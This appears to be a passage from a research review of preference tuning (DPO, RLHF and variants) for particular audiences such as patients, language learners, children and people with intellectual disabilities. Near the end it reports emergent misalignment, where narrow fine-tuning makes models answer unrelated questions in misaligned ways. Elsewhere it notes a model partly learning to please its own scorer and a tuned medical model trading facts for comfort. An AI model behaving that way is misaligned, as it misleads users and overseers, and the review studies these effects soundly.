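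Both comparisons used models that are now old, and neither involved a defined audience. *StatLLaMA* (2026) describes a small project to build a model for statistics, whose developers chose DPO for a more practical reason. They tried GRPO first, but the results depended heavily on the settings and data mix, and gains on one benchmark often came with losses on another.

### Training DPO on the model's own answers

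On-policy data are responses that the model writes during training. RLHF always uses them, while ordinary DPO uses responses collected beforehand, often from other models. Iterative DPO combines the two approaches:

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs.
2. Have the current policy write several answers to each prompt.
3. Use the reward model to pick the best and the worst of them, which form a new pair.
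4. Run DPO on the new pairs, then return to step 2 with the updated policy.

Researchers also call this online DPO, especially when the rounds are short. People can do the choosing in step 3 instead of a reward model.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) measured what the extra rounds contribute. They relabelled HH-RLHF with a large "gold" reward model instead of people, then used several methods to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same pairs. They used the gold model to measure how often each resulting model's answers beat the preferred responses in the data.

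| Method | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.9% | 0.92 hours |
| DPO with the reward model's probabilities (DP3O) | 53.2% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 61.1% | 2.67 hours |

Iterative DPO achieved this gain without any new choices from raters. The reward model can't contain more information about the raters than the original pairs do, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it captures their preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit score does. To test this, they developed DP3O, which keeps the original responses but softens the labels. If the reward model estimates that 80% of raters would choose A, training aims partly for 80% instead of treating A as the certain winner.

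DP3O closed about two-fifths of the gap. It still differs from iterative DPO by eight points, which is substantial, although the paper describes their performance as comparable. Much of that difference probably comes from training on the model's own answers, where the reward model can correct mistakes that the policy actually makes.

Xu and colleagues also found that extra rounds helped, but unevenly. On a safety dataset, four rounds raised the share of safe answers from 71.8% to 99.9%, about the same as PPO, but the answers were still much less helpful than PPO's. Extra rounds also do not always make up for an inflexible policy. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which online DPO did no better than ordinary DPO.

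A small amount of on-policy data may be enough. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data on-policy by using the model's own answers as rejected responses, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. With weaker preferred responses, the same change added only about two points.

They also tested a design that a hospital might consider, in which approved leaflet text is always the preferred response and the model's latest answer is always the rejected one. They showed mathematically that, with a small β, this amounts to little more than SFT on the preferred text. In their experiments it scored 37.6, compared with 35.8 for SFT. The hospital could therefore train on the leaflets directly, without building pairs.

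### Careless choices and divided raters

A reward model can average out some labelling mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on randomly flipped labels, which contain nothing to learn. DPO's implicit score memorised the labels, while the explicit reward model stayed at chance. This suggests that DPO is more likely than an explicit reward model to learn one patient's misclick as though it were a real preference.

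But a reward model that has learned too little can do more damage, because iterative training uses it repeatedly. The researchers repeated their comparison after reversing some of the choices.

| Choices reversed | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 53.2% | 61.1% |
| 30% | 32.3% | 47.8% | 41.6% |
| 45% | 23.1% | 25.6% | 5.9% |

With 45% of choices reversed, an 80% preference appears in the data as a 53% preference. Iterative DPO then got worse from round to round, and its final answers beat the starting model's only 17% of the time. Ordinary DPO learned little from such data but did no comparable harm. Before starting extra rounds, a developer should therefore check that the reward model predicts new raters' choices clearly better than chance.

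Removing doubtful pairs can also remove useful training data. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, dropping the pairs in which both answers were safe raised the share of safe answers from 80.8% to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell sharply. The model had learned from those pairs which of two acceptable answers was more useful.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which keeps the doubtful pairs but prevents overconfident predictions about them. The method requires the share of votes for each response, q. It assumes that the true share could differ from q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where the developer sets ρ, and trains on the value in that range that is worst for the current policy.

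In the example where eight in ten patients chose A, setting ρ to 0.1 means that DPO-PRO treats the 80% as 67% once the policy favours A, so the target margin falls from 1.39 to about 0.72. If the vote had been 52 to 48, the range would include 50%, so the best margin would be zero and the model would learn no preference between the two. With one vote per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the range disappears and the method becomes ordinary DPO. A hospital that wants this protection therefore has to collect several votes on each pair.

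Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on a task from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week, so the model writes a formula that ranks who should get one, following an instruction such as prioritising young, low-income women. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair of formulas ten times, based on simulated results, which produced 9,500 pairs labelled with the share of votes each formula received. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the tuned model's formulas beat those in the training data.

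With clean data, DPO won 55.0% of the time and DPO-PRO only 35.3%. With 30% of the preferences reversed, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Resistance to noise can explain a smaller fall but not a large improvement, which suggests that the results vary a good deal between runs. On UltraFeedback the differences were small, and ordinary DPO was slightly ahead with 30% of preferences reversed. No mothers or health workers took part in the judging, so the reasoning behind DPO-PRO supports it more than these results do.

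### Choosing a method for an audience

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends DPO when the preference pairs are varied and high-quality. It recommends PPO when the pairs cover little of what the model might write and the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost. Most projects that tailor a model to an audience have narrow data, which points to PPO, but also a small budget, which points to DPO.

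A hospital with a few hundred patient choices probably shouldn't use them for RLHF or DPO. It would learn more by using them to compare prompts or to test whether an existing reward model predicts its patients' choices. With one or two thousand, it could start cautiously by training a reward model to pick the best of several answers. This leaves the language model unchanged, and the hospital can drop the reward model if it fails on new patients.

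With several thousand choices and raters who mostly agree, DPO is the sensible default. It is cheap enough to repeat with different settings, and the hospital can spend what it saves on a second round of choices between the tuned model's own answers. If patients make those choices, the hospital doesn't have to rely on a reward model that might be weak, and patients can reject answers like C. The answers they compare still need to differ in ways they care about.

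Full RLHF makes more sense for a large, long-lived service that can keep collecting choices, has engineers who can tune reinforcement learning, and will reuse the reward model to filter answers or compare new models. If raters are divided, the hospital should first collect several votes per pair and find out which raters disagree. DP3O or DPO-PRO can keep a model from treating a 55% majority as unanimous, but if the split is between newly diagnosed patients and experienced ones, a single policy will still have to serve both groups.

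## What tuning for a defined audience has achieved

Few studies have trained a model on a particular audience's choices and then asked that audience whether the results were better. The most thorough, on simplified German for people with intellectual disabilities, found no reliable improvement for those readers. Other studies report larger gains, but they mostly measured them with language models, formulas or ratings from people outside the audience.

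### What a fair test needs

Members of the audience should judge the tuned model's outputs. A language model or an expert may make the same mistakes as whoever chose the training pairs, and would then score the tuned model higher for repeating them.

A fair test also compares the tuned model with the same model just before preference tuning, because SFT may already have produced most of the improvement, and with an untuned model given a good prompt describing the audience. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientists and engineers from other fields generally found GPT-4o-mini's simplified summaries, produced without tuning, easier to understand than the expert-written originals. They also noticed awkward phrasing and lost technical precision. Because the easiest way to simplify a text is to leave out the difficult parts, the test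 also has to check that the simplified version keeps the original meaning.

Readers can like a text without understanding it, so it helps to test comprehension separately. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 4,563 people answered multiple-choice questions after reading either an original text, on a subject such as medicine, law or finance, or a model's simplified version. Those who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher. The model improved its own drafts and had no preference tuning, but the same test would work for a tuned model. For example, a hospital could show patients an explanation of their HbA1c result and ask whether 7.8% is in the diabetic range.

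The test also has to be large enough to detect a real preference. With 50 comparisons, a tuned model must win at least 32 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A model that readers actually prefer 60% of the time would win that many in only about a third of such tests.

### Simplified German for people with intellectual disabilities

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) worked with 15 people who had mild to moderate intellectual disabilities. An Austrian partner organisation supported these participants during the sessions. Four native German speakers with expertise in text simplification judged the same 3,009 pairs.

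The researchers started from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which their developers had adapted to German. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 3,600 professionally simplified sentences from Austrian news. Each model then wrote 20 simplifications of each of 8,000 new sentences. From these, thirteen proficient German speakers paired good simplifications that kept the original meaning but used different strategies, such as splitting a sentence or rewording it.

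The readers saw two simplifications on a tablet and chose one by pressing a button labelled "I understand this text better". A coordinator read the instructions aloud and demonstrated the task. The app didn't show the original sentence, to reduce the amount of reading. Only two of the four experts could see it.

The researchers then used DPO (β = 0.1) to train one version of each model on the readers' choices and another on the experts', with about 2,400 training pairs per version. The table shows how often each version's implicit score ranked held-out pairs the same way its own group had. It also shows how often judges from that group preferred the version's new texts to those of the SFT model it started from, averaged over four judges.

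| Starting model | Pairs ranked correctly: readers | Pairs ranked correctly: experts | Tuned text preferred: readers | Tuned text preferred: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo-Llama (8B) | 52.1% | 61.2% | 44.5% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 51.5% | 61.0% | 39.5% | 50% |
| LeoLM-Mistral (7B) | 43.8% | 61.2% | 47% | 55% |

With about 300 held-out pairs per group, guessing would usually score between 44% and 56%. So the models learned nothing detectable from the readers' choices and a modest amount from the experts'.

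To compare new texts, the researchers invited back the four readers whose earlier judgments had been most self-consistent. Each judged 50 pairs per model. Three of the four leaned towards the untuned texts, and none of the three tuned models did significantly better than its untuned version.

The experts' preference for the tuned version of DiscoLeo-Llama was statistically significant with all four included. For LeoLM-Mistral, it was significant only when the researchers excluded one expert, who had preferred the untuned version of every model. Excluding a judge for disagreeing makes a result less convincing, especially when that judge was the most self-consistent of the four. This expert was also one of the two who could see the original sentences, so they may have noticed meaning that the tuned models had lost. However, the other expert who saw the originals preferred the tuned texts.

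There is some evidence that the tuned models' simplifications lost meaning. BERTScore uses a language model's internal representations to measure how closely a text matches a reference, here a professional's simplification. It fell for all six tuned models, dropping from 0.90 to 0.79 for the DiscoLeo-Llama version trained on readers' choices. Gao and colleagues interpret the decline as a loss of meaning, although a faithful simplification that differs from the professional's would also score lower.

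The models trained on experts' choices did at least write simpler German. On a readability formula based on word and sentence length, where 4 is very simple and 15 very complex, they scored 4.0–4.8, down from 5.9–6.5 before DPO. The models trained on readers' choices scored 5.7–6.2. The study didn't include an untuned model with a good prompt, so it can't show that DPO was the best way to get the improvement the experts saw.

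The experts' choices were not a good substitute for the readers'. When the expert-trained models were tested on choices made by the four most consistent readers, accuracy stayed close to 50%. A hospital that asks nurses to choose for patients could get a clean dataset and a model that fits it well, but still not learn what patients want.

### Why the readers' choices were hard to learn from

The readers agreed with one another about as often as they would have by chance. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from −0.016 to 0.019, depending on which model had written the pairs. For the experts, it ranged from 0.248 to 0.536.

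Different tastes may partly explain why the readers disagreed with each other, but they can't explain why readers contradicted their own earlier choices. The researchers measured each person's consistency by showing some pairs twice. On Cohen's kappa, which has a similar scale, seven of the ten readers with enough repeated pairs scored below 0.07, and the highest scored 0.30. The experts scored between 0.38 and 0.76. With only about 40 repeats per person, an individual score could easily be off by 0.15, but the overall pattern is clear.

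The app put the texts in random order, but the readers also favoured the one on the right. They chose the left-hand text 36.65% of the time, compared with 47.44% for the experts. This imbalance would arise if readers picked the right-hand text automatically in about 27% of pairs and showed no bias in the rest. The bias doesn't seem large enough to explain the lack of agreement. If each reader had an 80% chance of preferring the same text as the others, alpha would be about 0.36 without the bias and about 0.19 with it.

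The task was probably a large part of the problem. The people who built the pairs had deliberately chosen two good simplifications of a single sentence, with no surrounding article. Readers sometimes struggled to choose because the two were very similar or suited them equally well. Readers with no preference still had to pick one, and in the training data those picks look the same as real preferences.

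Too little data can't be the whole explanation, since the same number of pairs was enough for the experts' choices. Noisier choices need more data to average out, but this audience would find it hard to provide more. In the final evaluation, the readers completed about 60 pairs an hour and the experts about 180.

Some readers' choices seem to contain a usable signal. When the researchers trained only on pairs from the four most self-consistent readers, accuracy on those readers' held-out choices was 61% for Llama and 58% for LeoLM-Mistral, but still only 51% for DiscoLeo-Llama. These test sets were smaller, so the figures are less certain. Keeping only consistent readers might also exclude the people who most need simple text. Gao and colleagues suggest asking readers to rate one text at a time and training with KTO, which would at least spare readers from having to compare texts.

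Simplification by language models may still help such readers. *Two papers on text simplification accepted at LREC 2026* (2026) reports on a German study led by Luisa Carrer, who also worked on the DPO study. The study included readers with and without cognitive impairments and found that such simplification can improve comprehension. For an audience that finds comparisons difficult, asking a few questions about each text may reveal more than asking which of two texts they prefer.

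A hospital can test whether its patients have this difficulty by repeating some pairs in reverse order during a small pilot. If patients make the same choice barely more than half the time, the hospital should change the task before collecting thousands of pairs.

### Writing at a language learner's level

Some audiences are defined by a written standard. The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), for example, grades language ability from A1, for beginners, to C2. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakova and Sorokin (2026) tuned an 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT model to rewrite advanced Russian for learners at levels A1, A2 and B1.

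The preferences came from a separate scoring model rather than from learners. The language model wrote up to seven versions of each text, and the scoring model estimated their difficulty. The version that best suited the target level became the preferred response, and a less suitable one the rejected response. The researchers used SFT on the preferred versions and then DPO with β = 0.1.

By the scorer's estimate, the untuned model hit the target level for 44% of popular-science texts and 60% of educational ones when the prompt named the level. SFT alone raised these shares to at most 61% and 69%, while the best DPO model reached 92% and 82%.

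When an audience wants a middle level, the rejected examples need to fall on both sides of it. In one dataset, the B1 pairs always preferred the most difficult version to the simplest. This was meant to stop the model from oversimplifying, but DPO taught it to keep making texts harder, and its B1 accuracy on science texts fell from 74% to 10%. When about 30% of the rejected texts were too hard instead of too easy, accuracy was 59%. The best model reached 81% with about 40% too hard and more varied source texts. Similarly, in the experiment with bold headings, a model that had learned to prefer three headings to two wrote 81 headings.

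Since the same scorer chose the pairs and graded the results, the model may partly have learned just to score well. A small human check supports that concern. The scorer rated all of the best model's A1 texts as A1, but one annotator, who checked the grammar of 60 texts across the three levels, found the A1 science texts 0.6 of a level too hard on average. Overall, 45 of the 60 texts matched their target level.

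Three native speakers also rated the 60 texts from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how well they preserved the original content. Most average ratings for A2 and B1 were above 4.7. At A1, fluency fell to 3.1–3.3 and content to 3.5. Sentences in the tuned model's A1 texts averaged 3.5 words, compared with 17.8 in the originals. In one original sentence, expensive city land led to crowded apartment blocks, where the cheaper flats often looked out on dark, treeless courtyards. The A1 version, which is curt like answer C in the HbA1c example, begins, "The city is expensive. The houses are close together." It doesn't mention cheap flats or connect the price of land to the crowding.

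Wu, Arase and Nagata (2025), in *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, compare tuning with good prompts, which most of these studies do not. They wrote separate instructions for different groups of English learners, had a language model use them to choose preference pairs, and trained several small models on those pairs with a method related to DPO. For general rewriting of single sentences, tuning improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama only slightly more than adding examples to the prompt did. The model scored 66.9 with a plain prompt, 70.0 with examples in the prompt, and 70.2 after tuning.

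Tuning helped much more with whole documents that needed added explanations, where the prompt with examples scored 39.5 and the tuned model scored 52.6. Tuning also made the model less likely to cut too much. Deletions fell from 68% of its edits to 50%, close to the 48% in professional simplifications. But SFT on about 1,700 professionally simplified documents scored 52.4, so the main advantage of preference tuning was that nobody had to write those examples. These scores are all automatic, and Wu and colleagues leave a thorough human evaluation to future work.

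### Comforting replies for patients

Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, tried to make medical answers more reassuring. They took about 50,000 real exchanges from an online health service and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them so that the patient sounded frightened, anxious, embarrassed, frustrated or distrustful and the doctor's reply was soothing. They used the soothing reply as the preferred response and the doctor's original reply as the rejected one.

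These pairs reflect the researchers' assumption about what patients prefer. The two responses in each pair also differ in much more than how comforting they are, because a language model wrote one and a doctor typed the other as a quick reply. DPO may therefore also have taught the model to write longer, more polished responses that sound more like GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and had another language model score how empathetic, comforting and reassuring its answers were. The average score was 0.54 for the original model, 0.64 with a prompt asking for emotional replies, 0.64 after SFT and 0.67 after DPO. The prompt alone achieved about three-quarters of DPO's improvement. To check medical knowledge, they measured how many words the answers shared with the doctors' replies. DPO did better than the prompt on most of these measures but worse than SFT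 or KTO. However, an answer can share many words with a doctor's reply and still give the wrong advice.

The sample answers are more informative. One patient with burning pain and pins and needles in their feet asked whether a test could show if the nerves were damaged or dead. The SFT model suggested nerve compression, a neurologist and an MRI scan. The DPO model offered sympathy, an appointment and unspecified "potential treatments", without suggesting a cause or a test. Another patient was terrified of HIV despite several negative tests over three months. The DPO model told them they were doing the right thing and offered to prescribe antiretroviral drugs. The SFT model's reply was also bad, since it included the claim that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV". A model this small is a poor source of medical advice however a developer tunes it, but DPO seems to have replaced some of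 the answer with comfort.

That trade-off may be avoidable. *Empathy by Design* (2025), another study of DPO for healthcare conversations, reports that factual consistency improved by roughly 7–10% while empathy and readability scores also rose. Those scores are also automatic, so neither set of results shows whether patients felt better or understood more.

### Answers for children

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, built KIDLlama, an 8-billion-parameter model for children aged 7 to 11. They trained it using written criteria instead of children's choices. Several strong models wrote answers and revised them after criticism from a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For SFT, the researchers kept 22,097 answers with perfect scores for safety, age-appropriate language, emotional support and other qualities. They then applied a form of GRPO in which a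 smaller model, trained to imitate the judge, scored and criticised KIDLlama's answers.

Prompting was also very effective here. The researchers tested 13 existing models on questions a child might ask, worded without any sign that the user was a child. Adding an instruction that the user was a child aged 7–11 raised the average score by 1.67 points on a five-point scale. Rewording the question to suggest that a child was speaking, without that instruction, raised it by only 0.89. The highest-scoring model with the instruction, Qwen-3.6-27B, reached 4.98, so the judge model's scores could show almost no further benefit from tuning.

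Three annotators compared KIDLlama with the much larger Qwen model on 90 questions, preferring KIDLlama in 53, 56 and 53 cases and Qwen in 27, 34 and 37. A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology also preferred KIDLlama in blind comparisons, although they thought it used too much conditional language and sometimes validated the child's feelings too much.

The researchers also checked 16 answers for guidance about which adults a child could turn to. KIDLlama's answers named a safe person, such as a teacher or school nurse, every time, while those from the model it was built from never did. Training on children's own choices probably would not have produced this useful change.

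The human preference tests of KIDLlama are some of the better evidence that a small tuned model can beat a larger one for a defined audience. But they didn't compare KIDLlama with its SFT version, so they don't measure how much the reinforcement learning added. The judges were also adults, who can say whether an answer seems suitable for a nine-year-old, but not whether a nine-year-old would understand it or keep reading.

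### Judges from the same country

KIDLlama's training included rules about family, school and asking for help in Pakistan, China, India and Nigeria. Three annotators from each country compared its answers with Qwen's on 50 examples. Their combined judgments favored KIDLlama by 69% to 25% in Pakistan, 64% to 21% in China, 58% to 19% in India and 43% to 28% in Nigeria. The rest were ties.

People from one country don't always disagree this much. *CARE* (2025), which collected native speakers' preferences between answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, reports consistently high agreement. Personal taste may matter less in judging answers about a culture than in deciding how to talk to a child.

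In Nigeria, two of the three annotators preferred KIDLlama in 60% and 62% of cases. The third preferred it in 6%, preferred Qwen in 30% and rated the rest as ties. Based on the third annotator alone, the tuning would have appeared to fail.

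## What changes when the raters are a narrow group

A fine-tuned model responds only to the prompt, so two people who type the same question get answers from the same distribution, whether or not anyone like them rated the response pairs. If the raters were 15 patients from one clinic, their idea of a clear or kind answer becomes the default for everyone who uses the model.

The plain, reassuring response A looks like the normal way to explain an HbA1c result, so readers can't tell that 15 people rejected response B, or that a different 15 might have chosen it. The developer can miss the raters' influence too, because the held-out choices used to test the model usually come from the same raters, and a model that has learned their standards thoroughly will do well on them.

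How much this matters depends on how differently other people would have chosen, and on how much of the difference survives training.

### Training the same models on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had an uncensored 7-billion-parameter model answer gender-related prompts, many of them deliberately provocative, and sometimes told it to respond as a particular kind of person, such as someone empathetic or someone who believes in patriarchy. Then 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings.

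Raters disagreed about the same answer in about 85% of cases, and some of the disagreement followed demographic lines. In the paper's headline figure, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. That is a difference in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82), which is smaller than it sounds. If 40% of women would call an answer toxic, about 35% of men would.

The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether each answer showed emotional awareness. The table gives the average difference across the seven models. All three differences were statistically significant.

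| Groups | Quality | Difference in the survey | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating were 18% lower | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds of a higher rating were 27% higher | 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants' odds of a higher rating were 44% higher | 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings |

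In each row, the model trained on the more lenient group's ratings scored worse. Men, for example, saw less toxicity, and the models trained on their ratings wrote more toxic answers. Training on lenient ratings may simply have changed the models less.

The emotional awareness result has another possible explanation, because GPT-4o-mini judged which responses showed it. Black participants saw emotional awareness more often than White participants did, and they may recognise forms of it that GPT-4o-mini misses. A model trained on their ratings could then score lower and still suit Black readers better. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but the groups never judged the models trained on their ratings.

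The differences are small in absolute terms. A gap of 0.049 means about five more emotionally aware answers in every 100. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, and the toxicity gap between groups is about a seventh of that. But the same training raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, so the gap between groups in emotional awareness is more than half the size of the gain.

It is also unclear how much the results reflect the groups rather than the particular people who took part. Agreement within groups was low, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so "conservative preferences" here means the average of people who often disagreed with one another. Only 138 participants were Black, which limits that comparison to at most 690 ratings on each side. The seven models aren't seven independent tests, because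 all were trained on the same people's ratings and would reflect the same quirks. The study doesn't compare models trained on two random halves of one group, which would have shown how much models differ by chance. It is good evidence that changing the raters can change the model, but much weaker evidence about what any particular group's model would be like.

### Scales, votes and algorithms

Ali and colleagues also tested several ways of turning disagreeing ratings into training data, using toxicity as the measure.

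| Ratings used for each answer | Change in toxicity from the untuned models |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's, picked at random | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and that keeping every rating is 53% more effective than taking a majority vote. Part of the advantage probably comes from having more data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 different answers, and requiring unanimity would have left about 260 of those answers. However, averaging also gives one rating per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that majority voting was a poor method here. With about three raters per answer and a five-point scale, ties must have been common, and the researchers broke them at random.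 That would explain why a majority vote did hardly better than picking one rater.

For a hospital, the lesson is to store every rating and not reduce them to a single verdict too early. Five-point ratings also worked better than yes-or-no ones, cutting toxicity by 0.242 compared with 0.198. But the yes-or-no version collapsed the five-point ratings and dropped the neutral ones, so it also contained less data.

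DPO did much better than GRPO when the models were trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. It cut toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for GRPO, and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.029. This is weak evidence about the two algorithms in general, because the paper doesn't explain how it scored the new answers that GRPO generates during training. It defines the reward by participants' ratings, but no participant has seen those answers.

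### Opinions in general-purpose models

People have worried that a few raters' views could spread to everyone since the first widely used chatbots. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models. They compared each model's distribution of answers with those of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 means the distributions are identical.

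The base models, trained only on internet text, were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. For the base model davinci, the closeness scores were 0.774 for liberals and 0.772 for very conservative people. For the tuned text-davinci-003, they were 0.721 and 0.661.

Both scores fell, so the tuned model resembled liberals less than the base model did, and resembled conservatives much less. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas real liberals disagree with one another. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues call this almost a caricature of the group. A small β can exaggerate an audience's tastes in the same way.

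The tuned models best matched groups that resembled the contractors who rated responses for InstructGPT. People over 65, who were almost absent from that panel, were among the groups the models matched worst. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the contractors' opinions had passed into the models, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. The one tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, didn't show the same shift, so human feedback doesn't always move a model in this direction.

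Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared open models before and after tuning, using survey answers from seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2 matched Nigerian opinion better than American opinion by 2.5 percentage points, but after Meta tuned it for chat, it matched American opinion better by 3.5 points. Its answers also moved towards American opinion relative to Jordanian and Chinese opinion, but not relative to German or Australian opinion.

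The other tuned models showed similar trends, even though GPT-4 chose the preferred responses in their data, so a narrow human panel can't be the whole explanation. A single model can also be a narrow source of preferences, and the examples used for SFT may matter more than either the human panel or the model rater.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, separated the effects of the two stages. They asked models 550 questions about contested topics at many points during training and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. The models' values changed quickly, and mostly during SFT. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the WildChat logs raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions,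 instead made it more supportive of immigration.

Preference tuning on UltraFeedback then changed the model's values much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which fits most of their figures, but PPO raised support on climate questions by 0.20. They found that the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets usually express nearly the same values, so the choices contain little information about values. When they built pairs of responses that expressed clearly different values, preference tuning did change the model's values.

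In the results for men and women, or liberals and conservatives, some of the answers that participants rated came from a model told to believe in patriarchy, and others from one told to promote equality. Raters choosing between two ordinary chatbot answers would have had less chance to express their values, and their background would probably have affected the model less. A hospital that wants to know whose standards its model follows should therefore also ask who wrote the SFT examples.

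Recent commercial models still match some people's opinions better than others'. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated and less religious. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement differed by 0.04 between people living most comfortably on their income and those finding it hardest, and by 0.09 between Swedes and Bulgarians. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may account for some of the pattern. They tested the models only in English, and only after training was finished, so the results don't show which stage of training causes the skew.

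An instruction in the prompt can reduce these gaps but may not close them. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a given group, most came somewhat closer to that group's opinions, but the models still matched some groups much better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports a similar limit for reward models. They matched several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes, even when the prompt described the target group.

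### Dialects

A model can also work less well for people who write differently from those it learned from. Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English, and asked models to guess the word from the players' hints. Before tuning, the models' accuracy was about 5–8% in all three dialects. Supervised fine-tuning raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as many as 17.

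Preference tuning added little to this gap, so the raters were probably not the main cause. The same study found that tuning mostly for English improved reading comprehension in other languages. Tülu 2, one of the models, improved in all nine languages tested, even though only about 13% of its SFT data was in a language other than English. Evidently, a fairly small share of examples from outside the main group can help a lot.

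More recent work has found the problem at every stage. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Every model family, including GPT-5.5, did worse on the vernacular version. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words found only in African American English than to words found only in the standard dialect, but they often penalised whole passages of reasoning written in African American English, depending on the task and the model. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) had already examined reward models' bias against this dialect.

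A hospital whose raters speak several dialects should still test the tuned model with questions written in each one. Patients whose questions the model misunderstands will get worse answers, even if those answers are explained the way they prefer.

### How far a narrow preference spreads

When a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' preferences between explanations of test results, it expects the model to explain test results differently. It would be more worrying if the training also changed what the model says about money or politics.

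Ali and colleagues found no sign of such spreading between the two qualities they measured. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not significantly change the model's emotional awareness, and the groups whose ratings did change emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity. They conclude that a model can learn a group's preferences without unintended shifts in its other behavior.

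Betley and colleagues, by contrast, showed that training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which recounts their work, also reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions from zero to 40.7%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts from other areas.

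Those datasets are much more harmful than patients' choices about tone, but even matters of taste may have some effect. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, describes fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. Of the coherent answers to eight unrelated questions, 5.9% were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on the scatological ones, similar to the 4% that another group had reported for insecure code. These datasets may have been unusual in other ways, so it is unknown whether most audiences' tastes would have the same effect.

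The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile given that they compare different things. Emergent misalignment researchers compare a tuned model with the original, whereas Ali and colleagues looked for spreading by comparing one group's model with another's. Other experiments by Ali and colleagues show that the effects of training did spread from one trait to another, although the differences between groups did not. DPO on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on emotional awareness did, and DPO on emotional awareness alone cut toxicity by about 0.15.

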